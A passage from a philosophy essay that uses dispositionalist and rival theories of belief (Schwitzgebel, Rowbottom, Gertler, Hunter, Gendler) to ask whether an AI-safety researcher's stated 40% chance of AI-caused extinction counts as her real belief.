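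Schwitzgebel does, though, list low confidence as one familiar way of falling short of the pattern for outright belief. As Joe's confidence declines, he will say "let me check" instead of offering a beer, and he will be less surprised to find none. A person who is 75% sure may count as believing for some purposes and only as suspecting for others. Schwitzgebel rejects the rule that any credence above 0.5 is a belief, which he thinks is as artificial as calling a colour genuinely yellow because it is 55% yellow, 25% blue and 20% red.

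Ana is unsure whether AI will cause human extinction, and this does not make her irrational or divided. Whether she has an in-between belief is a separate question, which depends on whether she fits the pattern for someone who is 40% confident.

Schwitzgebel's remarks on low confidence suggest most of that pattern, though he doesn't set it out. A person who gives extinction by 2050 a 40% chance would say so when asked, and would object to both "almost certain" and "practically impossible". She would infer that survival has a 60% chance. In choices that depend on the world after 2050, she would give some weight to both outcomes. Extinction would shock her even though she had considered it a live possibility, and convincing news that the danger had passed would greatly relieve her. If ordinary people picture her much as they picture a patient with a bad prognosis, she would also be frightened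 at least some of the time.

Most of this pattern would fit 30% about as well as 40%, because someone at 30% would hedge, worry and feel relief in much the same way. Only what Ana says and calculates can distinguish the two. It would therefore be unreasonable to expect her feelings or habits to match the exact figure. She should count as departing from the pattern only where her dispositions suit someone who gives extinction a negligible chance.

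Schwitzgebel remarks that single numbers are often inadequate for describing degrees of belief, because people can depart from the pattern in many respects at once. Ana's statements, for example, fit a credence of 40%. Her career also fits 40%, but it would fit 5% too, since a small chance of losing everyone can justify a change of job. Her steady pulse looks more like that of a person who thinks the risk is close to zero. An average of, say, 20% would not describe her, because a person with a settled credence of 20% would say "20%". People can use the 40% figure to predict what Ana will say and how she will calculate, but they need a longer description for the rest.

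### Ana, disposition by disposition

The table compares Ana with the pattern for a 40% credence.

| Disposition | What Ana does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| What she says | Gives 40% without hesitation, and defends it against higher and lower figures | Matching |
| What she infers | Follows the argument through and revises details, but has never applied the figure to her pension | Matching in discussion, untested elsewhere |
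| What she chooses | Left a well-paid job because of the risk | Matching |
| How she plans | Pays into a pension that she cannot draw until after 2050 | Probably matching |
| What she imagines | Describes the last week only in general terms and returns to the argument | Failing, but partly excused |
| What she feels | Sleeps well, and her pulse stays level at the word "extinction" | Failing |
| What surprises her | Felt a jolt when a model did what she had predicted | Failing, but for a different belief |

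Ana's pension payments are hardly evidence that she doesn't believe the 40%, since a person who had fully taken it in might save too. But Ana never did the sum, and she may be paying out of habit. If someone pointed this out and she did the sum that evening, she would resemble Ellen, a student of Spanish whom Schwitzgebel describes. Ellen agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses "anarquista" as a masculine noun for a man. She has never noticed the conflict. If Ana did the sum, found that she should stop paying, and dismissed the result as silly, that would be a much more serious departure from the pattern.

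Ana has a better excuse for failing to imagine extinction. Nobody knows how a superintelligent system would kill people, so she has no definite scene to picture. Schwitzgebel discusses a child who has learned for a test that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but isn't sure whether Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. If the child pictures the landing, she may picture the wrong people. Schwitzgebel treats such ignorance as only a partial excuse, and says that whether the child believes the fact depends on what one wants to know. Someone predicting her mark in a quiz on dates can say that she believes it. Ana is better off than the child, since she knows what extinction is and lacks only details that nobody has. But she could picture some possible versions of it, as a person worried about burglary pictures a burglar without knowing who will come, and she seems not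 to try.

The jolt concerns her belief about what AI systems would be able to do by last spring, not her 40%. Someone who fully expected the model to succeed should have felt little surprise when it did. She may have been less sure of her prediction than it sounded on paper, and people sometimes jump at things they know are coming, such as the bang after a lit fuse. Even so, her reaction suggests that some of her beliefs about AI had not shaped her ordinary expectations.

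### Does useful calm count as an excuse?

Ana's missing fear is the clearest departure, and she could reasonably defend it. She works on preventing the catastrophe, she works better when calm, and dread would help nobody. If this is an excuse in Schwitzgebel's sense, her calm doesn't count against her belief at all.

Useful calm can be an excuse. An emergency doctor whose hands are steady while a patient is bleeding does not think the wound is trivial. The demands of the job hold back fear she would otherwise feel, and she may shake in the car park afterwards. Her calm is also limited, like Joe's silence with the bomb in his kitchen. If Ana's calm had the same excuse, her fear should appear when she stops working, for instance on holiday or at three in the morning. But she sleeps well, and nothing in her story suggests she is ever afraid.

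Calm can be useful without being produced by its usefulness. A man who hasn't heard about a gas leak in his building sleeps soundly and is better rested for it, but his sleep isn't evidence of courage. Ana's need to work can serve as an excuse only if it is what keeps the fear away. Something like this seems to be true of Hinton, who avoids thinking about what may happen to his family. It doesn't seem to be true of Carlsmith, because the danger did not feel real to him in the first place.

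Accepting the excuse for everyone would also violate Schwitzgebel's rule of thumb about limits. Fear is unpleasant and usually gets in the way of careful work, so almost anyone who doesn't fear a danger could say that calm is more useful. We could then learn nothing about people's beliefs from what frightens them.

So on this account Ana's calm is a real departure from the stereotype of the belief, unless she gets frightened in circumstances that her story leaves out. I am less sure how much this matters. Schwitzgebel notes that a person who feels no disappointment on losing something he had counted on is strange, but has not necessarily reasoned badly. The stereotype may also be wrong. According to *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), a post on Schwitzgebel's blog, it can come from everyday psychology or from science. If most people who sincerely estimate remote, abstract dangers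 feel little, as the research on risk and feeling suggests, a scientific stereotype of such an estimate might leave out fear, and Ana would then fit it nearly perfectly. But if we removed every inconvenient reaction from the stereotype in this way, any common failure to take a belief to heart would become part of believing.

Ana is in a much better position than Juliet, who makes hundreds of particular judgments, about this essay or that applicant, that contradict what she says in general. Schwitzgebel treats failures of inference and judgment as especially important in separating Juliet from the person on the glass floor. So far Ana's known failures are mostly of feeling and imagination, which puts her between the two, and closer to the glass floor. Only failures of judgment would move her towards Juliet. If she regularly did things like turning down £70 today in favour of £100 after 2050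 because she would "want it when she's seventy", or advising a nephew on a forty-year career without thinking of the risk, then her 40% would affect her arguments and little else.

Some people who state a p(doom) are probably in that position already. Schwitzgebel uses the word "wraith" for a thought that feels like a sincere judgment while it lasts but has almost no dispositions behind it. His examples include a student who approvingly repeats a sentence of Kant but barely understands it, and a worried person who tells herself that everything will be fine. A dinner party guest who says "oh, maybe 30%" and never thinks about it again may have produced a wraith. Ana's estimate is not a wraith, because she left her job over it.

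Schwitzgebel holds that Ben knows the bridge is closed even while he drives towards it. On his view, knowing involves a capacity and believing involves a tendency. Ben knows about the closure because he can bring it to mind and use it, but he doesn't fully believe it because he doesn't reliably do so. Most epistemologists disagree, because they think knowledge requires belief. If Schwitzgebel is right, a researcher whose estimate is well founded could know how great the danger is and only partly believe it. That is close to Hinton's description of seeing a threat intellectually without having come to terms with it. Schwitzgebel also allows that Ben may fully believe that the bridge is closed for a moment, as he reads the email, before his old habits return. Carlsmith's "fire alarm" on first playing with a new language model could have been a similar moment, when his feelings briefly matched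 his other dispositions.

### Representations in the mind

Most philosophers of mind are instead representationalists. They usually hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it, perhaps something like a sentence, that the mind stores and uses in reasoning and action. In *Against dispositionalism* (2017), Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who is also alief's main critic, defend this view against Schwitzgebel. They argue that a list of dispositions describes what believers do without explaining why they do it.

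They first deny that people like Juliet pose a problem for their view. Schwitzgebel had objected that representations seem to be either present or absent, with no room for in-between cases. They reply that the mind may store beliefs in separate fragments and use different fragments on different occasions. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east to west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, and it took him some time to notice the conflict. Juliet may store an egalitarian belief that she consults when she speaks and a racist one that drives her quick reactions. Access to a belief also comes in degrees. A person who is slowly forgetting a name may still store it but need more and more prompting to retrieve it. They think that when it is hard to say whether such people have a belief, it is because the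 stories leave out details.

Their other objections concern what beliefs do.

The first objection is about causes. Beliefs make people act, but a glass's fragility does not break it without a blow, so something underlying a disposition must cause the behavior. If that is a type of brain state, they say, nobody has found one that corresponds to any given belief. If it is a mental representation, Schwitzgebel has become a representationalist.

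Another objection to the dispositional account comes from a card-sorting experiment. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although both groups are looking for the same cards. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain this by saying that the second group's representation contains negations, which take time to process. A dispositionalist can report the difference in speed but cannot explain it.

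They also point to regular ways in which beliefs change. As in the experiment with the $1 and $20 payments, people tend to bring their opinions into line with what they have done. Even people with amnesia, who can't remember how they first ranked a set of items, later rank the one they chose higher and the one they rejected lower. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the subject of teenagers and drugs brings Geraldine's conflicting beliefs together, and she relieves the discomfort by judging her friend harshly. Inference also seems to follow regular rules, with the mind applying a logical rule to the structure of a sentence. After reading "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", people respond faster to an 8 when a 3 has just flashed up too briefly to notice, but a hidden 8 does not speed up their response to a 3.

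### The reply and how far it succeeds

Schwitzgebel (2023) replies in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* by raising three problems for representationalism, which he thinks commits its defenders to an oversimplified picture of how the mind works.

The Problem of Causal Specification is about which representation causes a given action. Ana left her job because of the danger. She may have stored "there is a 40% chance of extinction by 2050", "AI could kill everyone" and "nothing else matters as much as this", among many similar thoughts. A representationalist has to say that some of these caused her to leave and others did not, and it's hard to see what would make one answer right.

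The Problem of Tacit Belief is about which representations a person stores. In Schwitzgebel's earlier example, he believes that there are eight planets, and he also seems to believe that there are fewer than nine. Whether he also believes that there are fewer than ten, or fewer than 127, is less clear. He finds it implausible that a sharp line divides the beliefs he stores from those he could quickly work out. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum had already answered that experiments could find the line, because retrieving a stored belief generally takes less time than inferring a new one. But they admit that speed alone can't show whether a belief is stored. Remembering an old password may take longer than working out, for the first time, whether the universe has more atoms than America has had presidents called Bush.

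The Problem of Indiscrete Belief is about gradual change and in-between cases. Fragments and degrees of access solve much of it. Schwitzgebel conceded that a representationalist can allow in-between cases, and that talk of beliefs in boxes merely makes them easy to overlook. So he can't claim that only a dispositional account allows for Juliet's case.

A credence like Ana's raises another problem, which Schwitzgebel mentions in a note. Representationalists, who take beliefs to be stored representations, must say what a belief held with 40% confidence is. Ana might store the sentence "there is a 40% chance of extinction" and believe it fully, or she might store "AI will cause extinction" with a strength of 0.4 attached. If people store every claim in which they have middling confidence, they must store an enormous number of them. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum discuss what makes beliefs stronger,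 such as merely thinking about them, but they don't explain how a person could hold a stored representation with 40% confidence.

Schwitzgebel has a better answer about causes than Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow. He is willing to identify a person's belief with whatever underlies the relevant dispositions in that person. This doesn't require everyone who shares the belief to have the same brain state, so the failure to find one is no objection. But he can't explain why people with such different brains behave alike when they share a belief, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum have the advantage there. Their experiments are good evidence that the mind contains structured representations and reasons with them, and a list of dispositions does not predict the amnesia result or the result with the flashed 3.

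But Schwitzgebel can accept that such representations exist. He denies that believing consists in having one, and the experiments don't show that it does. He imagines Andi, whose brain contains the mental sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall". She would guess three feet if asked, and would be amazed to hear the truth. Hardly anyone would say that she believes the sentence in her head. A representationalist can answer that a sentence counts as a belief only if it plays the right role in her thinking and behaviour, but then whether she believes it again depends largely on her dispositions.

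Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that people acquire beliefs automatically, and that a claim rejected on first reading can gain strength over time as the reader forgets its unreliable source. If so, a researcher who has read a hundred predictions of doom and a hundred dismissals may, in their sense of the word, believe many of both. That may help to explain some odd opinions. But when Ana's friends ask whether she really believes her number, they want to know whether she thinks and lives as someone with that estimate would, and this would not tell them.

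Schwitzgebel's account therefore suits the question about the researchers better, though representationalism could explain more. In another blog post, *dispositionalism vs representationalism* (2016), he says he would abandon dispositionalism immediately if scientists found the particular structure that a person has whenever she believes that her daughter is at school.

Suppose a test showed that Ana responds to "I will be alive in 2055" as quickly as she does to her own address. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could take this as evidence that she stores a belief in her survival alongside her 40% estimate. Schwitzgebel would add the quick response to her profile, but would still want to know whether she turns down the £70.

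## Accounts on which researchers hold two beliefs, switch between them, or believe what they deny

Schwitzgebel thinks some questions about what a person believes have no yes-or-no answer, but other philosophers who write about divided people give definite answers. Darrell Rowbottom thinks such a person's credence may change with the situation, and Brie Gertler thinks the person may hold two contradictory beliefs. David Hunter thinks people can believe things they sincerely deny. On these accounts, Ana's estimate could change with the situation, she could hold two estimates, or she could fail to believe the estimate she gives.

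### A credence that changes with the situation

Suppose Ana's credence in extinction by 2050 is 40% during a seminar, drops to 1% when she meets a pension adviser, and goes back up when she returns to work. Her answer in the seminar would then be sincere and her pension plan sensible, because each would fit her credence at the time.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*, offered this kind of explanation as a rival to in-between belief. He treats every credence as relative to some background information, because how confident a person is in a claim depends on what else they take to be true. His later paper *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?* gives the example of his own high confidence that the Earth will survive the next decade, which he would lose if the news reported that an asteroid the size of the moon was about to hit it. He explains in a similar way why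 Kaipeng, the Stoic, sincerely says in the barracks that death is not bad but trembles on the battlefield. Kaipeng's credence that death is bad might be 0.1 when he thinks death is far off and 0.9 when he thinks it is imminent. He may not see the change coming, because people can be wrong about their own credences.

Credences can also change with mood, even when the information stays the same. Schwitzgebel's character Antonio feels sure that God exists at the birth of a child and finds the idea foolish when the church gossips invade his house. Rowbottom suggests that Antonio's credence is highest when he feels wonder, lower when he is calm and lowest when he is irritated. This explanation suits Hinton, whose outlook also changes with his mood. It fits Ana badly, since she gave 40% both before and after the evening that made her jump.

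Schwitzgebel objects that the shifting view leaves no overall attitude to report. Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but underrates her black students, still believes something about the matter when she is mowing the lawn and thinking about neither, just as people still have beliefs when they are asleep. Rowbottom replies that credences need not change with every change of scene. Juliet's may stay the same while she mows, washes up and sleeps, and change only when she meets or imagines a black person. If we want a single answer, we usually give the value for a calm state, as Rowbottom does when describing a friend with bipolar disorder.

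This is a good reply, and it would give Ana an overall attitude, a credence of 40% except when she plans for her old age. But Schwitzgebel describes his computer similarly, as stable except after a print job. The two philosophers still disagree about whether Ana really has a credence of 1% at the pension office or only behaves in some ways like a person who does.

Schwitzgebel also objects that the conflicting reactions can occur together. Juliet may undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality while she agrees with its conclusion. Ana might likewise sign a pension form while telling a colleague on the phone that extinction is 40% likely. Rowbottom answers that her credence could be switching too fast for anyone to notice, or that she could be sincere but mistaken about what it is. Either is possible, but if he can use both replies whenever he needs them, it is hard to imagine an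 observation that would count against him. He claims only that shifting is one reasonable explanation of some cases, and he thinks it most plausible when a person's information or emotions change a great deal, which Ana's do not when she signs the form.

### Whether the swings could be coherent

Credences often change without any irrationality. Suppose Ana is waiting for the result of a safety test, which she thinks is equally likely to be good or bad. A good result would lower her credence in extinction to 20%, and a bad one would raise it to 60%. Her credence now should be the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities:

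0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

So she can expect her credence to change and still keep it at 40% today, because she can't tell whether it will rise or fall. But she knows it will fall when she visits the pension office. If she is certain on Thursday that her credence will be 1% on Friday, and expects to learn nothing relevant in between, her credence should already be 1%, or she should regard Friday's credence as a mistake.

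One could treat being at the pension office as evidence, so that her credence in extinction given that she is there is 1%. The rules of probability allow this, but it would be odd to think that an appointment with an adviser is evidence that AI is safe. It also wouldn't explain why her credence goes back up. When she returns to the seminar on Monday, she still knows about Friday's visit, so it should still count as evidence.

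A trader who knew Ana's schedule could also make money from her. Ignoring interest, a ticket that pays £100 in 2051 if humanity has survived is worth £60 to her during Thursday's seminar and £99 at the pension office on Friday. If the trader buys the ticket from her on Thursday and sells it back on Friday at those prices, she loses £39 whether or not humanity survives. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair when she makes them but together guarantee a loss.

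Rowbottom can accept this, because he doesn't claim that shifting is always rational, and he mentions Dutch books himself when discussing irrational shifts. Ana's credences could be coherent at each moment and still be irrational over the week. But forgetting would be a better excuse. At the pension office she may not have the arguments about AI in mind, and without them she would be far less worried. Her credence would then have dropped because she was temporarily not using some of her evidence.

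### Two beliefs that contradict each other

Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, describes Nick, whose family taught him that spilling salt brings bad luck unless he immediately throws a pinch over his shoulder. He now knows this is superstition, but when he spills salt he still has a sense of doom and feels compelled to throw some. When he is in a self-destructive mood, he deliberately spills salt and doesn't throw any.

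Gertler's argument that Nick is superstitious relies on two sets of conditions, either of which she thinks is enough for belief. People believe that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark if they have accepted this, stored it in memory and can easily recall it. People believe that spilling salt is unlucky if they avoid spilling it when they want to avoid bad luck, try to spill it when they want bad luck, and feel afraid when they think they have spilled some. Nick meets the salt conditions. He also seems to meet conditions like the Copenhagen ones for the claim that spilling salt is harmless, and Gertler agrees that he may believe this too. Her main argument depends only on the superstitious belief, but Schwitzgebel reads her as holding that such people believe both.

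Gertler uses Nick to challenge a popular account of how people know their own beliefs. The philosopher Gareth Evans observed that someone asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war answers by thinking about the world, not her own mind. Gertler replies that this can produce a new judgment instead of revealing an existing belief. In the research she cites, people who had to explain their feelings about a partner gave plausible reasons that were easy to put into words, and their attitudes often moved towards those reasons. She thinks the same can happen with beliefs. This is a serious concern about a p(doom), because the arguments for catastrophe are easy to put into words, while an expectation that rests on thousands of ordinary days is not. When Ana goes through the arguments and arrives at 40%, she learns what she judges now, but she may have a different expectation that this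 method doesn't reveal.

Gertler suggests that Nick could discover his superstition by vividly imagining the salt falling and noticing how he feels. This test gives mixed results for AI researchers. Carlsmith was terrified when he dreamed of a superintelligent system, so by this test he may have believed in the danger more than his waking calm suggested. But fear responds weakly to probability, so Ana might feel terror when she imagines catastrophe and ease when she imagines retirement, whether her credence in catastrophe was 5% or 95%.

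Schwitzgebel thinks it only causes confusion to say, without qualification, that someone believes both a claim and its opposite. We then have to explain in which respects the person acts on each, and he thinks that once we have done that, saying she believes both adds nothing. He compares this to calling his computer both reliable and unreliable. On his account, nobody could fully have both beliefs, because the two patterns of dispositions conflict. He admits that this reply assumes his own theory.

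In *Dissonance and Irrationality* (2014), Cristina Borgoni argues that in-between belief fails to capture the conflict inside such people, and that some of them have two contradictory beliefs. *Just Another Article on Moore's Paradox, but We Don't Believe That* similarly objects that in-between belief makes conflict look like ordinary uncertainty. Its example is a voter who bets on her candidate and also moves her business offshore in case the other one wins. She isn't in between in Schwitzgebel's sense, though, because someone who is fairly confident but not certain should do both. But no single credence makes sense of Nick both throwing salt over his shoulder and lecturing his relatives about superstition.

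The claim "there is a 40% chance of extinction by 2050" contradicts "the chance of extinction is negligible", but not "I will draw my pension", since it leaves a 60% chance of survival. Ana clearly meets the Copenhagen conditions for believing the 40% claim. To believe that the chance is negligible, under conditions like those for salt, she would have to do things that make sense only if it is negligible, but saving for old age also makes sense if the chance is 40%.

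### Separate stores of belief

Some representationalists explain Juliet by fragmentation, the view that a mind keeps its beliefs in several stores and uses one or another depending on the situation or task. Conflicting beliefs can last until something brings them together, as David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway did. Andy Egan extends the idea to credences, so a person can have several sets that guide different parts of her life. He argues that this can be useful when some of her sources of belief are unreliable, because it limits how far mistakes spread.

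Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo show that the information a person can use depends on what she is trying to do. Many people cannot name an English word ending in "mt" but say yes at once when asked whether "dreamt" is one. They had the information about the spelling but didn't recall it when asked for an example. Joseph Bendaña and Eric Mandelbaum go further, arguing that findings from cognitive science support separate stores of belief over a single connected web.

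In a well-known 1975 study, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley found that divers who had learned words under water recalled more of them under water than on land, but a replication attempt published in 2021 did not find the effect. Even good evidence that recall depends on cues shows only that people can't always use what they know. Lewis's example more directly supports the claim that they store opposite beliefs.

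Fragmentation is easy to confuse with Rowbottom's view, because on both Ana acts on 40% in the seminar and on 1% at the pension office. On Rowbottom's view her credence shifts, so she has only one at a time and loses the 40% until something brings it back, whereas on fragmentation she has both all week and uses one at a time. Fragmentation also improves on simply saying that Ana has contradictory beliefs, because it explains why she doesn't notice the conflict and predicts which belief will guide her in which place.

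Schwitzgebel is wary of dividing a person into parts. He asks how the parts would communicate, and how many beliefs and underlying brain systems they would have to duplicate. Ana, for example, needs to know her name, her salary and the year both in the seminar and at the pension office. Defenders of fragmentation can reply that the stores of belief overlap, and that Ana can hold the same belief in several of them. But then we need some way to tell where one store ends and the next begins. Otherwise we could invent a new store for every inconsistency.

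Ana's story gives fragmentation a little to explain, because she has never applied her 40% to her savings. If she did, we would expect her to notice a conflict between her two sets of beliefs, as Lewis did. But if saving turned out to make sense at 40%, the two sets might never have conflicted.

### Believing what one calls false

As Schwitzgebel reports it, Hunter holds an anti-judgment view, on which a divided person believes what their conduct suggests, not what they judge. For Hunter, believing something means tending to act and react in ways that would achieve one's goals if it were true. Juliet acts as if black people were less intelligent, so on this view she believes that they are, although she sincerely rejects this belief. Hunter calls such a belief alienated and compares it to the desire of a smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. On his view, Ana would believe that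 life will go on much as before, and would disown that belief whenever she thinks about AI.

This view has some appeal. Schwitzgebel says that if he had to choose, he would attribute the racist belief to Juliet, because that better describes how she treats people from day to day.

But Juliet would have to say, "I believe that black people are less intelligent, but they aren't," which is very strange. Her sentence resembles the philosopher G. E. Moore's example, "It's raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both parts of Moore's sentence could be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it. The sentence sounds absurd because a person who sincerely says that it is raining expresses a belief that it is, and then denies having that belief. Juliet similarly claims to believe that black people are less intelligent, and then expresses the opposite belief by saying that they aren't.

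Several philosophers think that a sentence like this can be reasonable. Gertler separates what Nick judges now from what he believes the rest of the time. If he says, "Spilling salt isn't unlucky, but I believe that it is," he may mean that he now judges it harmless but still has his old belief. She points out that people say such things in therapy, often as a step towards changing. In *Dissonance and Moorean Propositions*, Borgoni (2015) also argues that some divided people are justified in asserting such sentences.

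*Just Another Article* makes a bolder claim, that the state of mind itself can be rational. It considers a man who refuses to step onto the Skywalk although he lets his children cross. He may reasonably say, "It is safe, but I don't believe it is," because he has evidence of its safety that he can share with others, while his doubt comes from how the drop looks to him. He could not reasonably say, "It isn't safe, but I believe it is," because how the drop looks to him is no basis for telling others that the Skywalk is unsafe. Some statements of this kind are still irrational. For example, a dangerously thin anorexic who says, "I'm not fat, but I believe I am," and keeps starving himself is ignoring strong evidence of harm.

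A researcher might say, "There's a 40% chance that we'll all be killed, but I don't believe it." On this account she could be rational if she still acted on the 40% where it mattered, as Ana did when she changed jobs.

Schwitzgebel's deeper objection to Hunter's view is that sincerely rejecting a claim, arguing against it and reasoning from its opposite are all ways of not treating it as true. Any alienated belief therefore lacks part of the pattern of belief, and he concludes that people with alienated beliefs are always in between believing and not believing. Hunter can answer that his definition gives most weight to what people do. Borgoni (2015) gives him some support in *Dissonance and Doxastic Resistance*, where she argues that people can keep believing something they have judged false, and calls this a special kind of irrationality.

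Hunter's view fits Ana worse than it fits Juliet, even if alienated beliefs exist. Ana thinks life will more likely than not continue past 2050, so she has no reason to disown an expectation of survival as false. She could disown only the belief that survival is nearly certain, and her conduct doesn't clearly show that she has that belief. If conduct decides what people believe, her change of career is evidence that she does put the risk at 40%.

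### Regarding a sentence as true

According to Schwitzgebel, Fred Sommers distinguishes two ways of believing. Belief *de mundo* ("about the world") is taking the world to be a certain way, which an animal without language can do. Belief *de dicto* ("about what is said") is regarding a statement as true, which requires an idea of truth. His examples include an atheist who prays in a foxhole and a theist whose religion has no effect on the rest of his life. The theist regards "God exists" as true but does not take the world to be one that God made.

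Ana might likewise regard "there is a 40% chance of extinction" as true while taking the world to be one that will carry on. Carlsmith's description of people who treat the danger as a set of concepts to move around sounds very much like this. But it is hard to see how anyone could take the world to contain a 40% chance of something by 2050 the way an animal takes a room to contain food. If she can hold the estimate only *de dicto*, its absence from her animal-like picture of the world is no evidence either way about whether she is divided.

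Schwitzgebel thinks that Sommers's division is too neat for the cases he discusses. Juliet does more than regard a sentence about equality as true, since open racism disgusts her. Ben, the driver whose bridge is closed, might take the right turning if the car in front did and otherwise drive straight on towards the bridge, and neither reaction has more to do with sentences than the other. Sommers also leaves it unclear what a divided person believes overall. Schwitzgebel takes him to mean either that she believes both things or that neither answer is right, and the second is close to in-between belief. Ana doesn't fit the division either, because regarding a sentence as true does not by itself make anyone give up a good salary.

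### What would tell these accounts apart

Rowbottom admits that the rival accounts have similar empirical consequences. Still, we could compare their predictions by offering Ana £70 now for £100 after 2050 in different places. At a 40% risk she should normally accept, but at a 1% risk the £100 is worth up to £99 to her on average, so she should refuse. The table gives the most natural prediction for each account, although none of these philosophers discusses Ana.

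| Account | In the seminar | At the pension office | At the pension office, just after she has stated her 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting credence | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts, if saying it brings the 40% back |
| Contradictory beliefs | Either | Either | Either, perhaps with a struggle |
| Fragmentation | Accepts | Refuses | Notices a conflict and reconsiders |
| Alienated belief | Refuses, and admits that this is unjustified | Same | Same |
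| Sommers's division | Accepts if she works it out in words | Refuses if she acts without thinking | Accepts |

If Ana kept refusing everywhere while admitting that she had no good reason to, that would point to an alienated belief. If her choice depended on whether she calculated, regardless of where she was, Sommers's division would explain her behavior better. Knowing only that she has contradictory beliefs lets us predict almost nothing, because we also need to know which one she will act on.

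The shifting view and fragmentation are the hardest pair to separate, because Ana would act the same way on both views until someone reminded her of the 40%. Even then, her choice might not show which view was right. If she said "that doesn't fit what I've been planning", fragmentation would easily explain her remark, but Rowbottom could say that the reminder had changed her credence and she had then noticed the difference. Testing whether she still stored the 40% while choosing her pension would not help much either, since she could remember giving an estimate that she no longer held.

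If Ana took the £70 in all three situations, her choices would match her 40% and give no reason to think she had a second belief or a changing one.

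## Whether the stated probability is the researcher's real belief

When Ana says 40%, some of her friends take her at her word, because she has thought hard about it and means it. Others say that nobody who really believed it could sleep so well or keep paying into a pension. Philosophers have argued for both positions. Gendler and Aaron Zimmerman agree with the friends who trust Ana's word. On their "pro-judgment" view, someone whose judgment conflicts with their feelings or behavior believes what they sincerely judge to be true.

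### Evidence as the mark of belief

Applied to Ana, their argument goes roughly as follows.

1. A person's belief changes when their evidence changes, and it guides what they do when they think before acting.
2. Ana's 40% does both. She has revised details of her view when people made good points, and she left her job because of it.
3. Ana's calm does neither. No argument produced it, and she doesn't consult it when she makes decisions.
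4. So the 40% is her belief, and her calm comes from something else, such as habit or an alief.

Gendler holds that a belief is "subject to immediate revision" when a person's overall evidence changes. A visitor who believes the Skywalk is safe would stop believing it as soon as a guard told her that the glass had cracked, but no assurance from the guard would stop her knees from shaking.

Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that no account of how much evidence a belief must respond to helps Gendler. If a belief had to respond to all the evidence, much of what people sincerely say would not express belief. His character Rich insists that there is nothing wrong with eating meat, and no description of slaughterhouses changes what he says, but a visit to one would. If a belief had to change at once, people who needed time to accept a surprising truth would not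 count as believing it, like a student who reads a proof several times before accepting that some infinities are larger than others. If a belief had to respond to only some evidence, many habits and gut reactions would count as beliefs too.

Careful thought doesn't always bring people closer to the evidence, either. In a study that Marley-Payne cites, basketball experts who had to analyse their reasons before predicting a game's result did worse than experts who simply predicted it. A p(doom) usually comes out of this kind of analysis. But the experts had formed their intuitions by watching many games, and nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so the study gives little reason to trust Ana's calm over the probability she calculated.

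Schwitzgebel thinks Gendler exaggerates how well avowals follow evidence and how badly habits do. When he starts using a new car park, he soon walks towards it without thinking, and his spontaneous reactions to "LOL" changed when he learned that it means "laughing out loud" and not "lots of love". Avowals can be much harder to change. He suspects that many liberals would be very slow to revise what they say about race and intelligence if good evidence began to point the other way, because it matters so much to their politics.

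A researcher's p(doom) can be hard to revise for similar reasons. Ana gave up a good salary because of the danger, as did many of her colleagues. If new evidence suggested 2%, she would have to accept that her sacrifice had achieved much less than she thought. Her story shows that she changes her mind about details, but not that she would give up the number. Her calm may come from the many days on which AI has killed nobody, which are good evidence about tomorrow but poor evidence about 2050.

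So Ana's estimate responds to evidence by any reasonable test, but her calm may also do so by the weaker tests. The argument gives her friends good reason to count the 40% as a belief, though it doesn't show that her reactions have no bearing on what she believes.

Zimmerman also argues that if a man absent-mindedly goes to throw something away where the bin used to be, it would be silly to call him ignorant or to reason with him about the bin's location, as we might if he believed it was still there. Schwitzgebel replies that our reactions to such people are mixed. Ben, who keeps driving towards the closed bridge, can reasonably call himself stupid for thinking it was open, and his wife can remind him of the email.

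Ana would get a mixed reaction too. Nobody would need to explain to her the case for a 40% risk. But if she helped a nephew plan his life up to 2070 without once thinking of the danger, a friend could fairly remind her of her estimate.

In later work, Zimmerman allows that animals without language have beliefs, so he no longer ties belief to speech. According to Schwitzgebel's *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* (2017), Zimmerman still gives priority to what people do attentively and with self-control. On this view, because Ana needed attention and self-control to change her career, that change counts for more than her pulse in deciding what she believes.

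### Looking at the world to find out what one believes

Like Evans, the philosopher Richard Moran thinks that people normally find out what they believe by thinking about the world. He holds that this works because thinking about whether something is true ordinarily settles whether one believes it. Webber (2015), in *Habituation and First-Person Authority*, explains that on this view "it is so" and "I believe that it is so" express a single judgment. A machine that read beliefs from the brain, however accurate, could not replace this ability, because someone who could discover her beliefs only by observing herself, as a stranger might, could not make up her own mind.

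Moran accepts that the method sometimes fails. He describes a patient in psychoanalysis who asks herself whether her sibling betrayed her, and concludes that the answer is no, or that she can't tell. Yet her own behaviour convinces her that she believes the betrayal happened. If Ana has a hidden belief that she is safe, as her sceptical friends suspect, Moran would say that something has gone wrong in her mind.

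Webber objects that old attitudes often persist in healthy people after they reach a contrary conclusion. Someone who has wanted for years to be an academic may decide on good grounds to leave academia, never doubt the decision, and still envy a friend who stayed. Webber attributes this to habituation. The more often a person uses an attitude in thinking and acting, the harder it is for one piece of reasoning to remove it.

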